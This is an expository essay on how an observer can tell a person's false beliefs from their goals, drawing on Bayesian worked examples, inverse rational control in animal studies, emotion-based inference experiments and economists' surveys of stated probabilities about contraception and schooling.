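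An observer who doesn't know what the person believes needs a change whose effect either doesn't depend on that belief or differs between people with different beliefs. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies incentives that elicit divergent behaviour, as the bonus at the food stall does. In the original kitchen, with tea on the left and coffee on the right, the observer could leave a jar of coffee on the counter in plain sight. Someone who wants coffee then doesn't need to remember where it is kept. A thousand trips left the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of an informed tea drinker. If coffee drinkers are 19 times as likely as tea drinkers to take the jar, seeing the person take it changes those odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of a coffee drinker with the cupboards mixed up.

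## What the person does over repeated episodes

An observer could not tell an informed tea drinker from a mistaken coffee drinker even after a thousand trips to the left cupboard, because someone always stopped the person before they saw what was inside. If the person gets to see inside, a second trip can be enough for the observer to tell which they are.

Suppose the tea and coffee come in identical unlabelled tins, so the person finds out which one they took only when they taste the drink. On Monday they go left and get tea. By Tuesday they know where the tea is, so their next trip is as informative as closing the cupboard door was, with a likelihood ratio of 19. If they go left again, the odds in favour of an informed tea drinker over a mistaken coffee drinker rise from 9:1 to 171:1. If they go right, the odds become about 2:1 in favour of the mistaken coffee drinker. Tasting the drink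 should correct a false belief and change the behaviour that depended on it, but it should not change the person's goal.

Later trips can establish what the person wants, but not whether they started with a mistaken belief. If they go to the right-hand cupboard for the rest of the month, the observer becomes almost certain that they want coffee. But the probability that on Monday they believed the cupboards were the other way round levels off at about 0.68, as it did when the observer learned the goal from another source, because Monday's trip could still have been a slip. Evidence about the old belief has to come from before the person corrected it. If they had fetched two tins from the left, on separate trips, before tasting either, the probability would be 0.98.

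### Four ways for a result to teach nothing

This reasoning assumes that the person sees the result, that the result bears on the belief, that they learn from it, and that their goal stays the same. The first assumption fails for someone who makes a drink for a colleague, leaves it on the desk and never hears about it.

A person can reasonably keep a mistaken belief even after a result that looks decisive. Suppose Harold, the man at the library door, is 95% sure that the library opens nine Sundays in ten, and gives the other 5% to the possibility that it never opens on Sundays. After finding it locked once, he should still be 66% sure that it opens on most Sundays. After finding it locked a second time, he should be only 16% sure. So an observer who sees him return the week after the first locked door should not conclude that he must be coming for the drop box.

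Slow learners only delay the observer's conclusion, but people who never learn limit how confident the observer can become. Suppose one in ten mistaken coffee drinkers assumes, after every cup of tea, that somebody mixed up the tins that day. Each further trip to the left makes it less likely that the person is a mistaken coffee drinker who learns, but it doesn't help rule out one who never learns, because they go left as often as tea drinkers do. The odds in favour of an informed tea drinker therefore start at 9 to 1 and level off at 90 to 1.

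Goals can also change, sometimes because of the results. William Brown models people whose preferences over recommended items shift with their past choices. A coffee drinker who gets tea by mistake for a month may come to like it, and an observer who sees no change in behaviour will conclude that they wanted tea all along. A tea drinker who gets bored and switches to the right will look like someone who has discovered a mistake. Timing helps the observer somewhat, since a correction should come soon after the result that prompted it, while boredom can set in on any day.

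### A restaurant the person never tries

People mostly see the results of what they choose to do, so a false belief can prevent the experience that would correct it. Suppose a person eats out every day. The restaurant they know is worth 5 a day to them. A new one has opened, and they think it will be worth 10 with probability q and otherwise 0. One visit would tell them which. With T days left, counting today, staying with the old restaurant is worth 5T. Trying the new one is worth

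q × 10T + (1 − q) × 5(T − 1)

because they either stay at the new one for good or lose today's 5 and go back. The second amount is larger when q exceeds 1/(T + 1).

The threshold also depends on how much the person would like the new restaurant at its best. If that value is v instead of 10, and v is more than 5, the threshold becomes 5 / ((v − 5) × T + 5).

| Days left | Threshold for q if the new food is worth 10 at best | If it is worth 6 at best | If it is worth 5 or less |
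|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | never worth trying |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.36 | never worth trying |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | never worth trying |

Someone who stays away with one day left may simply have doubts. Mild doubt doesn't explain staying away with 99 days left, because anyone who gave the place even a one-in-twenty chance of being worth 10 would have gone to find out. That person either is nearly certain, perhaps wrongly, that the food is bad or wouldn't much like it even if it were good. Watching the other 98 days does little to separate these two explanations, because the chance of good food needed to justify a visit rises as the days run out, so a person who had no reason to go on the first day has none later.

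An unplanned visit would distinguish the mistaken person from the one with different tastes. If the restaurant is good and a friend holds a birthday dinner there, the mistaken person will return the next day, but the other will not. An accidental visit can also reveal the difference. Someone who wanders into the wrong restaurant one day in twenty has less than a 1% chance of going 99 days without a visit, so this kind of false belief lasts only in people who rarely slip.

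The observer also has to know how patient the person is. If there is no last day and the person discounts each day by a factor of γ, trying the new place is worthwhile when q exceeds (1 − γ) / (2 − γ). This threshold is about 0.01 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.33 when γ is 0.5. A very impatient person with moderate doubts therefore stays away as consistently as a patient person who is sure the food is bad.

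The person may be unsure about their own tastes rather than the cooking. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) presents a theory and an experiment on people who have to learn what they like by experience. In the theory, people learn their taste for some goods over time but never for others, because of what it takes to try something new. In such a case the person is wrong about their own goal, and an observer who takes the avoidance as a settled preference will make the same mistake.

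### Watching someone find out

Other people do explore, and an observer can learn more from them while they are still making up their minds. The standard model of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) examines what an observer can learn about the payouts by watching someone choose among the machines. Once the person has settled on a favourite, their choices show only that it is the best, but the choices they made before settling can also show how much better it is than the others.

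Guo and colleagues study a person who scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with each try, and picks the option with the highest score. The closer an option is to the person's favourite, the more tries they need to rule it out. The number of tries is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap between the two, so a restaurant that someone gave up after five visits is about twice as far below their favourite as one they gave up after twenty. Guo and colleagues also prove that, whatever method an observer uses, the less the person explores, the less accurate the observer's estimates can be.

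Their method requires the observer to know the person's learning rule. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), the observer sees only the sequence of choices and knows neither the rule nor the rewards. The paper still assumes the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall against always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The diner who never tries the new restaurant is not a learner of this kind, so neither method deals with a false belief that keeps the person from seeing evidence against it.

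Unlike most models of choice, both lines of work let beliefs change from one choice to the next. Rawat and Rust point out that the usual account of rational inattention covers a single decision. To extend it to repeated decisions, the analyst has to treat the person's current beliefs about each option as part of the state and update them after every result. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* raises the same difficulty for machines meant to assist people, who are often still learning what they want while the machine observes them.

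### Choosing one place more often than another

Someone can see every result, learn from it and still keep choosing what they like less. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. The paper's model allows for both false beliefs and temptation. In it, a person walks around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat, and can choose between a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain.

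Evans and colleagues model temptation by dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, which favors immediate rewards. With k at 1 and delays in days, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. People who don't foresee that their preferences will shift like this set out for the cafe, pass a donut store and go in. Those who do foresee it take a longer route that avoids the store.

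The longer route has a rival explanation if it passes the noodle shop and the shop is closed. The person may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. In the model's posterior, what the route shows about how much the person values noodles depends on what they believed. If they were confident that the shop was open, the route is most probable when they also value noodles highly. If they thought it was closed, the route is equally probable however much they value noodles, so it provides no evidence about that value.

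Watching the person on a second day would help an observer tell a mistaken belief from a different goal. Someone who wanted noodles now knows about the closure and has no reason to take the long route again, while someone who is avoiding donuts will still take it.

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a single episode in their own words, without telling them what the person liked or knew. Forty people saw the long route with the noodle shop closed. Another 31 saw the person pass up the nearer donut store and end up at the farther one, which is on the way to the cafe. In both cases, people cited a false belief or an ordinary preference more often than temptation. One participant wrote of the second walk, "He did not know there was a closer location". The model's three highest-ranked explanations were the same as people's. Temptation scores lower in the model because it requires a narrow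 range of values, in which the person likes the cafe more than donuts, but not so much more that they could walk past the store.

People answered differently when they knew more. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the person knew the restaurants accurately, and saw two earlier episodes that suggested the person liked the cafe. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. This is to be expected when observers know the person's belief and nearly know the goal. However, these participants rated a fixed list of explanations instead of writing their own, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

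The last test used three episodes. The person ate at the donut chain twice, and once took the long route that avoids temptation and ate at the cafe. A model without temptation implies that they prefer donuts and that the cafe visit was noise. The full model gives a 0.59 probability that they prefer the cafe, and a higher one if the observer thinks large random errors are unlikely. Of 50 human judges, 27 (54%) also chose the cafe. This is close to an even split, so it is weak evidence that people's judgments match the model's result, but it suggests that many of the judges were not just counting visits.

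### Hundreds of trials with the same mistaken assumptions

Some false beliefs last because no single result contradicts them. Opening an empty box shows that it is empty now, but gives little information about how often food arrives. Neuroscientists who study animals in such tasks have developed a method called inverse rational control. They assume that an animal does what is best given its own beliefs about how the task works, which may be wrong, and look for the beliefs and rewards that best explain a long record of its behaviour.

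Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tried this in *Inverse Rational Control* on a simulated animal with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint of whether food is there. The animal's reward is 1 for food, minus 0.3 for each press of the button that opens a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. The animal understands how the task works but has the numbers wrong. For example, food appears in the first box with probability 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumes 0.2.

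The algorithm starts from a guess at the animal's assumptions and costs. It computes what an animal with those assumptions and costs would have believed at each moment, given the colours and food it had seen, and then adjusts the guess to make the animal's actual moves more probable. It repeats these two steps until the guess stops improving. After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true values, and the estimated beliefs about each box correlated strongly with the real ones.

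The remaining errors were correlated. Wu and colleagues report that a more optimistic expectation of food went with a higher penalty for pressing the button, which explained why the animal did not press more often. A simplified calculation shows how closely the two can offset each other. It omits the coloured lights and counts only the gain from one press, with food disappearing at a rate of 0.05. The animal knows that a box is empty just after opening it, and increasingly expects food as time passes.

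| Steps since the last opening | Chance of food if it appears at 0.2 | Minus a cost of 0.4 | Chance of food if it appears at 0.15 | Minus a cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

An optimist who finds pressing tiresome and a realist who minds it less expect almost the same gain at every delay. At the level of randomness in the simulation, their odds of pressing never differ by a factor of more than 1.3. An observer can distinguish the two explanations only after many presses, using the fact that each person's dislike of pressing stays constant while their expectation of food changes with the time since the last press.

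Wu and colleagues also simulated a second animal with the estimated values. It chose each action about as often as the first animal did, spent its time in the same places and waited about as long between presses. This confirms that the estimates describe the behaviour well, but not that they are the first animal's real assumptions, since two animals with somewhat different assumptions evidently behaved alike.

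Later work applied the method to steering. In the "firefly" task, a target flashes briefly on the ground of a virtual world, and the animal earns a reward if it stops close to where the target was. It has to judge its own movement from the texture flowing past. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) say that inferring both the rewards and the animal's assumptions about how the task works is in general an ill-posed problem. They can solve it only by restricting the possibilities to a few parameters. With simulated agents, the true values almost always fell within the 95% confidence intervals.

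In a longer paper under the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) first train a neural network to steer well under any set of assumptions and rewards in a given range. They then search for the set that makes an agent's steering most probable, averaging over what the agent might have perceived, since an experimenter can't observe the noise in its senses. They used 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 recorded moments for each, and found that more trials brought the best estimate closer to the true values.

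Repetition helps the observer in these studies for a different reason than it does in the kitchen. The animal updates its belief about whether there is food in the box or where the firefly was, but its assumptions about the task never change, so each trial gives the observer another choice made under the same assumptions. If a real animal learned the true rates halfway through, a single set of values would not describe either half of the record well. Daptardar and colleagues suggest treating the assumptions as slowly changing quantities. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which people learn over many trials how long events tend to last, so their beliefs shift from moment to moment.

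More recent methods separate other pairs of causes. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) distinguishes how unsure an agent is about what it perceives from how much it dislikes effort. One test used 50 simulated trajectories for each of 100 parameter sets. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers agents who gather information until they decide to stop. It estimates both what they want and the penalty they incur for gathering information.

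Wu, Daptardar and Kwon tested recovery only on simulated agents, whose assumptions the researchers had set themselves. A 2026 experiment, *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, had three macaques forage while the experimenters independently varied the timing of the food and the reliability of the cues. Both affected how the monkeys foraged, as did the effort of acting. This variation should make it easier to separate assumptions about food from a dislike of effort, but nobody can check the inferred assumptions against the monkeys' actual ones.

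### Disappointment and surprise

A person's face may show at once how a result compares with what they wanted and expected, so the observer need not always wait for the next episode. Someone who tastes tea will look disappointed if they wanted coffee, and surprised if they thought they had taken coffee. Suppose that disappointment shows 80% of the time in someone who wanted coffee and 10% of the time in someone who wanted tea. Seeing disappointment once then lowers the odds that the person is an informed tea drinker rather than a mistaken coffee drinker from 9 to 1 to about even. If surprise shows 70% of the time in people who expected coffee and 10% of the time in people who expected tea, seeing surprise as well makes the mistaken coffee drinker about 6 times as likely as the informed tea drinker. Disappointment without surprise suggests something else, such as a coffee drinker who knew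 that only tea was left.

Psychologists call this kind of inference reverse appraisal. According to the review *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a positive or negative expression may signal whether the outcome suited the person's desires, and surprise may signal whether it matched their beliefs. Observers seem to make much better use of positive and negative expressions than of surprise.

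The main evidence comes from *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Yang Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018). Participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. John then turns out to be alive or dead. Each of the eight resulting cases included a photograph of Grace's reaction, and participants rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was.

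When 52 people saw only Grace's reaction to the outcome, they worked out what she wanted in all eight cases, but rated the right combination of belief and desire highest in only two. A separate group rated how plausible each face was for each state of mind, and their ratings depended on what Grace wanted and hardly at all on what she believed. Her face therefore gave these observers almost no evidence about whether her belief was true or false (a likelihood ratio close to 1), which explains the first group's errors.

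A second photograph, showing Grace's reaction to what she expected before she knew the outcome, changed this. Shown both faces, 57 people rated the right combination highest in all eight cases. Grace's reaction to the known outcome reveals her goal, and her earlier reaction then reveals her belief. If John has died and Grace is sad, she wanted him to live. If she also looked happy beforehand, she must have expected him to live, so she was wrong about the plane.

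Wu and colleagues had expected participants to use surprise as well. Other people who saw the faces without the story could tell which ones contained surprise. Participants may have ignored it because they read surprise mixed with joy or sadness as stronger joy or sadness, or because a death is shocking even to someone who expected it. With unmixed expressions, including plain surprise at the outcome, participants picked the right combination in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the case in which Grace wanted John dead, thought he was safe, and looked surprised when he died.

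Children show a similar pattern. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, a study of 122 children with an average age of five, Wu and Schulz (2017) found that when a character's expression stayed positive or stayed negative, the children could tell what she wanted but not reliably what she had believed. In *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, slightly older children used a change of expression to infer both, but did not take surprise as a sign of a false belief. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) proposes that children understand desires before beliefs because thinking about a belief, unlike thinking about a desire, requires a recursive mental structure. That can't fully explain the pattern in Wu's adults, who inferred beliefs easily once they had a second photograph.

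In two further experiments, Grace puts white powder from an unlabelled container into John's coffee, believing it to be either poison or sugar. When her action made sense given her belief and desire, people could now infer both from one photograph. They made mistakes when her action didn't fit. For example, when Grace wanted John to live but thought the powder was poison, people saw from her face that she was glad he had survived and concluded that she had thought it was sugar. Adding the earlier photograph helped in only one of the four cases of this kind. People assumed that she would act on what she wanted, even when her expression was evidence against it. Wu and colleagues warn that observers may wrongly infer beliefs in the same way when someone acts under coercion or addiction.

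A Bayesian model that combines the action with the reactions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.95 or higher in every experiment. Without the reactions, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. The model took its likelihoods from other participants' ratings, so the fit shows that people are consistent when they infer expressions from mental states and mental states from expressions. As with the food trucks, it doesn't show that these inferences are correct, because the researchers composed Grace's expressions themselves. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, a 2024 study, found that the way people combine a face with its situation varies between individuals and between emotions.

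## What the person says when asked

An observer who sees someone walking towards the left-hand cupboard can question them before they open it. "Where is the coffee?" asks about the facts, and "Which drink do you want?" asks about the goal. Accurate answers to both would leave nothing to infer, but people misspeak, misremember and sometimes say what sounds polite. The observer therefore has to weigh an answer by its likelihood ratio, like any other observation.

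Suppose answers to either question are right 90% of the time. An answer to the factual question counts as right if it matches what the person believes, even if the belief is false. The observer has seen the person go left, but not what happens next.

| Reply | Chance of hearing it | Wants coffee | Has the cupboards swapped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before asking) | | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "on the left" | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
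| "on the right" | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "coffee" | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| "tea" | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The reply "on the left" makes it much more likely that the person wants coffee, although the question was not about what they want. Someone who thinks the coffee is on the left and is walking left probably wants it. Likewise, the reply "coffee" makes a swapped belief more likely, because the person is walking away from the coffee. If the person gives both replies, and errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other, the probability that they want coffee and are mistaken about where it is rises to 0.86.

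### What a question is worth

Asking takes up the person's time, and an answer is useful to a helper only if it might change what the helper does. The expected value of a question is

Σ P(answer) × (best expected payoff after that answer) − (best expected payoff without asking) − (cost of the interruption)

Suppose the helper is about to pour a drink, which is worth 1 if it is the one the person wants and 0 otherwise. Without asking, the helper pours tea and is right with probability 0.86. If the helper asks which drink the person wants and pours that, the probability rises to 0.90, a gain of 0.04 before subtracting anything for the interruption. Asking where the coffee is doesn't raise the probability. Even if the person answers "on the left", they are equally likely to want tea or coffee, so the helper can do no better than pour tea.

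Suppose the helper is deciding whether to call out that the coffee is on the right. The remark is worth 1 to a mistaken coffee drinker and −0.2 to anyone else. Without asking a question first, the helper should keep quiet, since speaking is worth 0.095 − 0.2 × 0.905 = −0.086 on average. Speaking only after the reply "on the left" is worth 0.067, and speaking only after "coffee" is worth 0.060. The factual question is slightly better here because it leads the helper to make the remark to fewer people who don't need it. If interrupting the person to ask reduces the value by 0.05, either question is still worth asking before correcting someone, but neither is worth asking before pouring.

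The factual question becomes more useful relative to the goal question if people report facts more reliably than wants. A guest may say "tea is fine" to save the host trouble, but has no such reason to misreport where they think the coffee is. In the pouring example, let f be the chance of a right answer about the coffee and g the chance of a right answer about the drink. When the answers are reliable enough to affect the choice, the factual question gains 0.9f − 0.81 and the goal question gains g − 0.86. If g is 0.9, the factual question is better when f exceeds about 0.94. If g is 0.95 or more, the factual question cannot be better, because even a perfectly reliable answer about the coffee would gain only 0.09.

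### Measuring beliefs instead of assuming them

Economists have gone furthest in asking people what they believe and then inferring what they want from their choices, though they started late. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) reports that the profession more or less prohibited data on what people say they think for many years, and that he found little scientific basis for this. Instead of collecting such data, economists usually assumed that people had rational expectations.

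Manski thinks that assumption is often "implausible in the extreme". To know what a degree is worth, a student would have to compare what graduates earn with what they would have earned without the degree, which nobody can observe. Labour economists have studied the question with far more data and still disagree, so school leavers are unlikely to all know the answer.

He shows what goes wrong with an example from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and the other player either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines proposers with two possible goals and three possible beliefs. A selfish proposer wants as much money as possible, while a fair-minded one cares equally about both players' payoffs. With $60 to divide, their best offers are:

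| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $15 | $30 |
| rises from 0% to 100% for half, slowly at first | $30 | $30 |
| rises from 0% to 100% only for an offer of everything | $30 | $40 |

Four of the six types offer half, so an observer learns little from the offer alone about whether a proposer is fair-minded. The observer could ask someone who offered $30 how likely the other player would have been to accept $15. If they say 75%, they have the first belief, and a selfish person with that belief would have offered $15, so this proposer must be fair-minded. If they say 25%, they have the third belief and must be selfish. If they say 33%, they have the second belief, and the observer still can't tell their goal because both goals lead to the same offer.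 An observer who knows a person's belief can infer their goal only when people with that belief and different goals would act differently.

Manski recommends asking for a percentage instead of a word such as "likely", because people use such words differently. In a trial before the 2000 American presidential election, he asked 50 people how likely they were to vote, both in words and as a percentage. Of the 36 who said they would definitely vote, most put the chance at 99% or 100%, but one put it at 80% and another at 85%. Among the ten who said "probably", one gave 40% and six gave 100%.

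When people state their probabilities, the analyst no longer has to assume that their beliefs are correct, only that they report them faithfully. But Manski acknowledges that the analyst still needs untestable assumptions about how preferences vary between people.

### Stated probabilities combined with choices

An observer can combine what people say with what they choose to work out how much they value something. Ann and Ben would each walk the same distance to a food stall that might be closed. From their choices, the observer can tell only that p × u, the probability that the stall is open times the value of eating there, is 4.5 for both. If Ann says there is a 90% chance that the stall is open, the observer can divide 4.5 by 0.9 and conclude that eating there is worth 5 to her. If Ben says 9%, the same calculation gives a value of 50 for him.

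Studies of contraception apply the same reasoning to many outcomes at once. A woman who uses no contraception may not much mind becoming pregnant, or may think it unlikely. She may also dislike the side effects or expect her partner to object. Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, asked women how likely they thought various outcomes were with each method, and combined their answers with data on the methods they used. The analysis covered 100 women, nearly all of whom already used modern contraception. Their choices depended most on how well a method works, whether it protects against sexually transmitted diseases and whether a partner would disapprove.

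Delavande found that the women's beliefs were consistent with the actual outcomes on average but varied widely from woman to woman. An analyst who assumed that every woman believed the correct figures would be about right for the group but wrong about many of its members, and would have to treat differences in belief as differences in taste. In *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, a review of this kind of work, Koşar and O'Dea (2022) report that using the women's own probabilities instead of the correct figures changed the estimates of what they wanted.

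In *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception* (2025), Miller, de Paula and Valente studied 584 women in southern Mozambique who said they did not want a child for at least two years. Thirty per cent of them used no contraception. Interviewers asked each woman to use 20 dried beans to show how likely she thought outcomes such as pregnancy were with each method she knew and with none. When asked about their chance of becoming pregnant within a year without contraception, the women who used none put it at 71% on average, and those who used injections put it at 82%. The World Health Organization's figure is 85%.

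The researchers then fitted a version of softmax choice in which a method's value depends on how likely the woman thinks each outcome is and how much that outcome matters to her. The survey supplied the probabilities, so they only had to estimate how much the outcomes matter. They used the results to predict how many more women would use contraception if something changed.

| Change | Predicted rise in use, in percentage points |
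|---|---|
| every partner approves of every method | 7.5 |
| women who underestimate the risk of pregnancy without contraception believe the average figure | 2.7 |
| every partner has the same wishes about children as the woman | 2.4 |
| no costs, waits or shortages | 1.1 |
| no side effects | 0.3 |
| correct beliefs about how well each method works | 0.1 |

Beliefs about how well the methods work were among the least accurate in the survey. On average, the women thought the chance of becoming pregnant within a year of using an implant was 25%, when it is at most about 1%. But this large error does little to explain their choices, and correcting it would hardly change them, because the women showed no clear preference for methods they thought more effective.

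Miller and colleagues could not have detected the second effect in the table if they had assumed that every woman knew the 85% figure, because a belief everyone shares cannot explain why some women use contraception and others don't.

Assuming that people's beliefs are correct can also reverse a policy recommendation. Koşar and O'Dea describe a 2020 study in which Kapor and colleagues looked at a US school district where parents ranked the schools they wanted. Parents could sometimes gain by ranking a school higher because it was easier to get into, so the rankings reflected both how much they liked each school and what they thought their chances were. The researchers surveyed parents about those chances and found that many were wrong. They concluded that families would be better off under a system in which nobody could gain by misstating their preferences. An analyst who assumed that parents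 knew their chances would have concluded that switching to that system would leave families worse off.

### Telling instead of asking

An observer can also tell the person the missing fact, such as the true odds of winning for someone who buys lottery tickets, and see whether the choice changes. If the information changes only the belief, any change in behaviour reflects how much that belief mattered to the choice.

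Wiswall and Zafar (2015) used this method to study how students choose a college major. As Koşar and O'Dea describe it, they estimated a model of the choice using both a survey of students' expectations and an experiment that gave the students information. As a made-up example, suppose a student thinks economics would pay her $40,000 a year more than history, and says she is twice as likely to choose economics as history. From this survey alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the reason is the money or that she enjoys economics. She then learns what graduates earn, lowers her estimate of the difference to $20,000, and says she is now 1.5 times as likely to choose economics.

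Her enjoyment of the subject is the same in both answers, so it cancels out when the researcher compares them. In a softmax model, each extra $20,000 in expected pay multiplies her odds by 2 / 1.5 = 1.33. With no difference in pay, the odds would be 1.5 / 1.33, or about 1.13 to 1, so she was choosing economics mainly for the money. Another student might lower her estimate by the same amount and still be twice as likely to choose economics, which would suggest that she likes the subject. Wiswall and Zafar concluded that expected earnings influence students' choices but tastes matter more.

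If a person's choice doesn't change after a correction, the observer has to know whether their belief changed. Someone who continues to the left-hand cupboard after hearing that the coffee is on the right may want tea, or may not trust the speaker. A second question about what the person now believes would distinguish these two explanations, and Miller and colleagues asked such a question.

Towards the end of their survey, the researchers told some of the women, chosen at random, that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Among the 113 who had given a lower figure for themselves, the average estimate rose 23.5 percentage points, from 56% to 80%. The share who said they intended to use contraception in future rose from 85% to 89% (4.4 points before rounding). The researchers' model, fitted to the women's earlier choices, predicted that a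 change in belief of this size would raise actual use by 4.8 points.

The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. An increase of 4.4 percentage points among 113 women is a net change of only five women, which could fairly easily arise by chance (p is between 0.05 and 0.1). The survey also measured what the women intended to do, not what they did.

The answers from the other women raise a further doubt. Those who had first estimated the risk at 85% or above lowered their estimates on average. This should have reduced their intention to use contraception, if anything, but it rose by 2.9 points. Miller and colleagues suggest that the message may have made these women more certain that the risk was high, or that some of them wanted to please the interviewer. If the message had a similar effect on the women who had underestimated the risk, only about 1.5 points of their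 4.4-point increase would come from the change in their estimates.

The researchers tested whether women were saying what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. A woman who merely repeats the figure she has just heard has not changed her belief, so her new answer should predict her intentions less well than her old one did. Among women who had underestimated the risk, the relation between beliefs and intentions was about the same before and after the message. This is some reassurance that the new answers were sincere, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

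### Rounded and careless answers

Manski reports that people give probabilities as willingly as they answer questions in words, although many economists expected them to refuse or to say only 0%, 50% or 100%. He also reports that people usually round to the nearest 5% and give more precise answers near 0% and 100%. Rounding causes little error in the middle of the scale but more at the low end. If Ben rounds his 9% to 10%, the observer will calculate that the food is worth 45 to him instead of 50. If his true figure were 7% and he rounded it to 5%, the observer would calculate 90 instead of 64.

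A bigger problem is that some people answer "50" when they mean they have no idea. If Ben did this, the food would appear to be worth only 9 to him. Manski suggests letting people give a range, so that someone with no idea can say "0 to 100" and those who still say "50" probably mean it.

Practice and simple checks can also help. In Mozambique, about 8% of the women at first gave a higher chance of becoming pregnant within one year than within five, which is impossible, and 5% still did so after the interviewer explained. When asked about rain, the women on average correctly gave a higher chance for January, in the wet season, than for October.

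One strange answer is weak evidence of a false belief. In a 1997 survey, American teenagers put their chance of dying before the age of 20 at 20% on average, when the true figure was about 0.4%. Manski notes that the same teenagers gave largely sensible answers about school, work and other parts of their lives. They may really have been that pessimistic about dying, or they may not have taken the question literally.

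Random errors in people's stated beliefs also affect conclusions about their goals. These errors usually make choices seem to depend less on beliefs than they really do, so an analyst will tend to attribute too much of the behaviour to what people want. Assuming that everyone's beliefs are correct leads to a more severe form of the same mistake.

### Answers that follow the choice

People may adjust what they say they believe to justify what they have already done. Someone who absent-mindedly walked to the left-hand cupboard may say, to avoid looking foolish, that the coffee is on the left. The observer would then mistake a belief stated to justify the action for the belief that caused it.

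Miller and colleagues looked for signs that women were shaping their answers to justify their choice of method. Women did not claim that their own method was especially reliable. Those using injections put the chance of becoming pregnant on them at 18%, about the same as other women did. Women who had used a method for longer, and so had more reason to defend it, were no more favourable about it than recent users. The researchers also point out that the questions covered one outcome at a time, so a woman would have had to plan ahead to make her answers support an excuse.

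This reply is reasonable for the risk of pregnancy, but less so for a partner's approval, which had the strongest influence on the choice of method in the model. Women using injections put the chance that their partner would approve of injections at 70% on average, compared with 49% to 58% in other groups of women. They may have chosen injections because their partners approved, or their partners may have come to accept a method already in use. The comparison of long-term and recent users is evidence against gradual acceptance, but it would not reveal partners who got used to a method quickly.

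### Questions that change the belief

Asking "Where is the coffee?" may make someone stop and remember. Suppose half of the people who have mixed up the cupboards realise their mistake on hearing the question and answer correctly. The reply "on the left" then raises the probability that the person wants coffee to 0.37 instead of 0.50, because fewer mistaken coffee drinkers give it. This may not matter to a helper, since anyone who has realised the mistake no longer needs correcting. But the reply is weaker evidence for an observer who wants to know why the person went left.

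Questions can also suggest an answer. Manski describes experiments in which people who have just heard a number give higher or lower estimates of an unrelated quantity depending on that number. The effect is weaker among people who know more about the subject. Researchers therefore try to write questions that don't hint at an answer. Dominitz and Manski, for example, asked students what they would earn with and without a degree but gave no reason why a student might end up in either situation, because a reason could have changed the student's estimate.

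### Goals that people cannot state

Some people don't know what they want, or know but can't say how much they want it. Economists partly avoid this problem by asking only about beliefs and inferring from people's choices how strongly they want things. But Miller and colleagues still chose their sample by asking women whether they wanted another child soon. A woman who expected contraception to be costly or unpleasant might have said yes, and the study would then have excluded her. All the women who qualified said they would certainly or probably give the same answer a month later, so they at least considered their wishes fairly stable.

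An observer can also ask what a person would do in a different situation, without actually changing the situation. One survey that Manski describes asked people aged 50 to 64 how likely they would be to buy part of their American public health insurance, and to be working full-time at 66, if the monthly premium stayed at about $45 and if it doubled to $90. The researcher does not need to know how people make these decisions, but must trust them to predict their own behaviour. Their answers separate beliefs from goals only as well as making the same change in real life would. For example, Ann and Ben would both truthfully say that they would stop going to the stall if the walk cost more than 4.5.

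### Paying people to be accurate

In laboratory experiments, researchers often pay people according to how close their stated probabilities are to the outcome. Under one common rule, a person who states probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Someone who cares only about the average payment does best by stating what they believe, but someone who dislikes risk does better by stating a probability closer to 50%, which makes the two payments more equal. For example, if their utility is the square root of the payment and they believe the chance is 90%, their best answer is about 83%.

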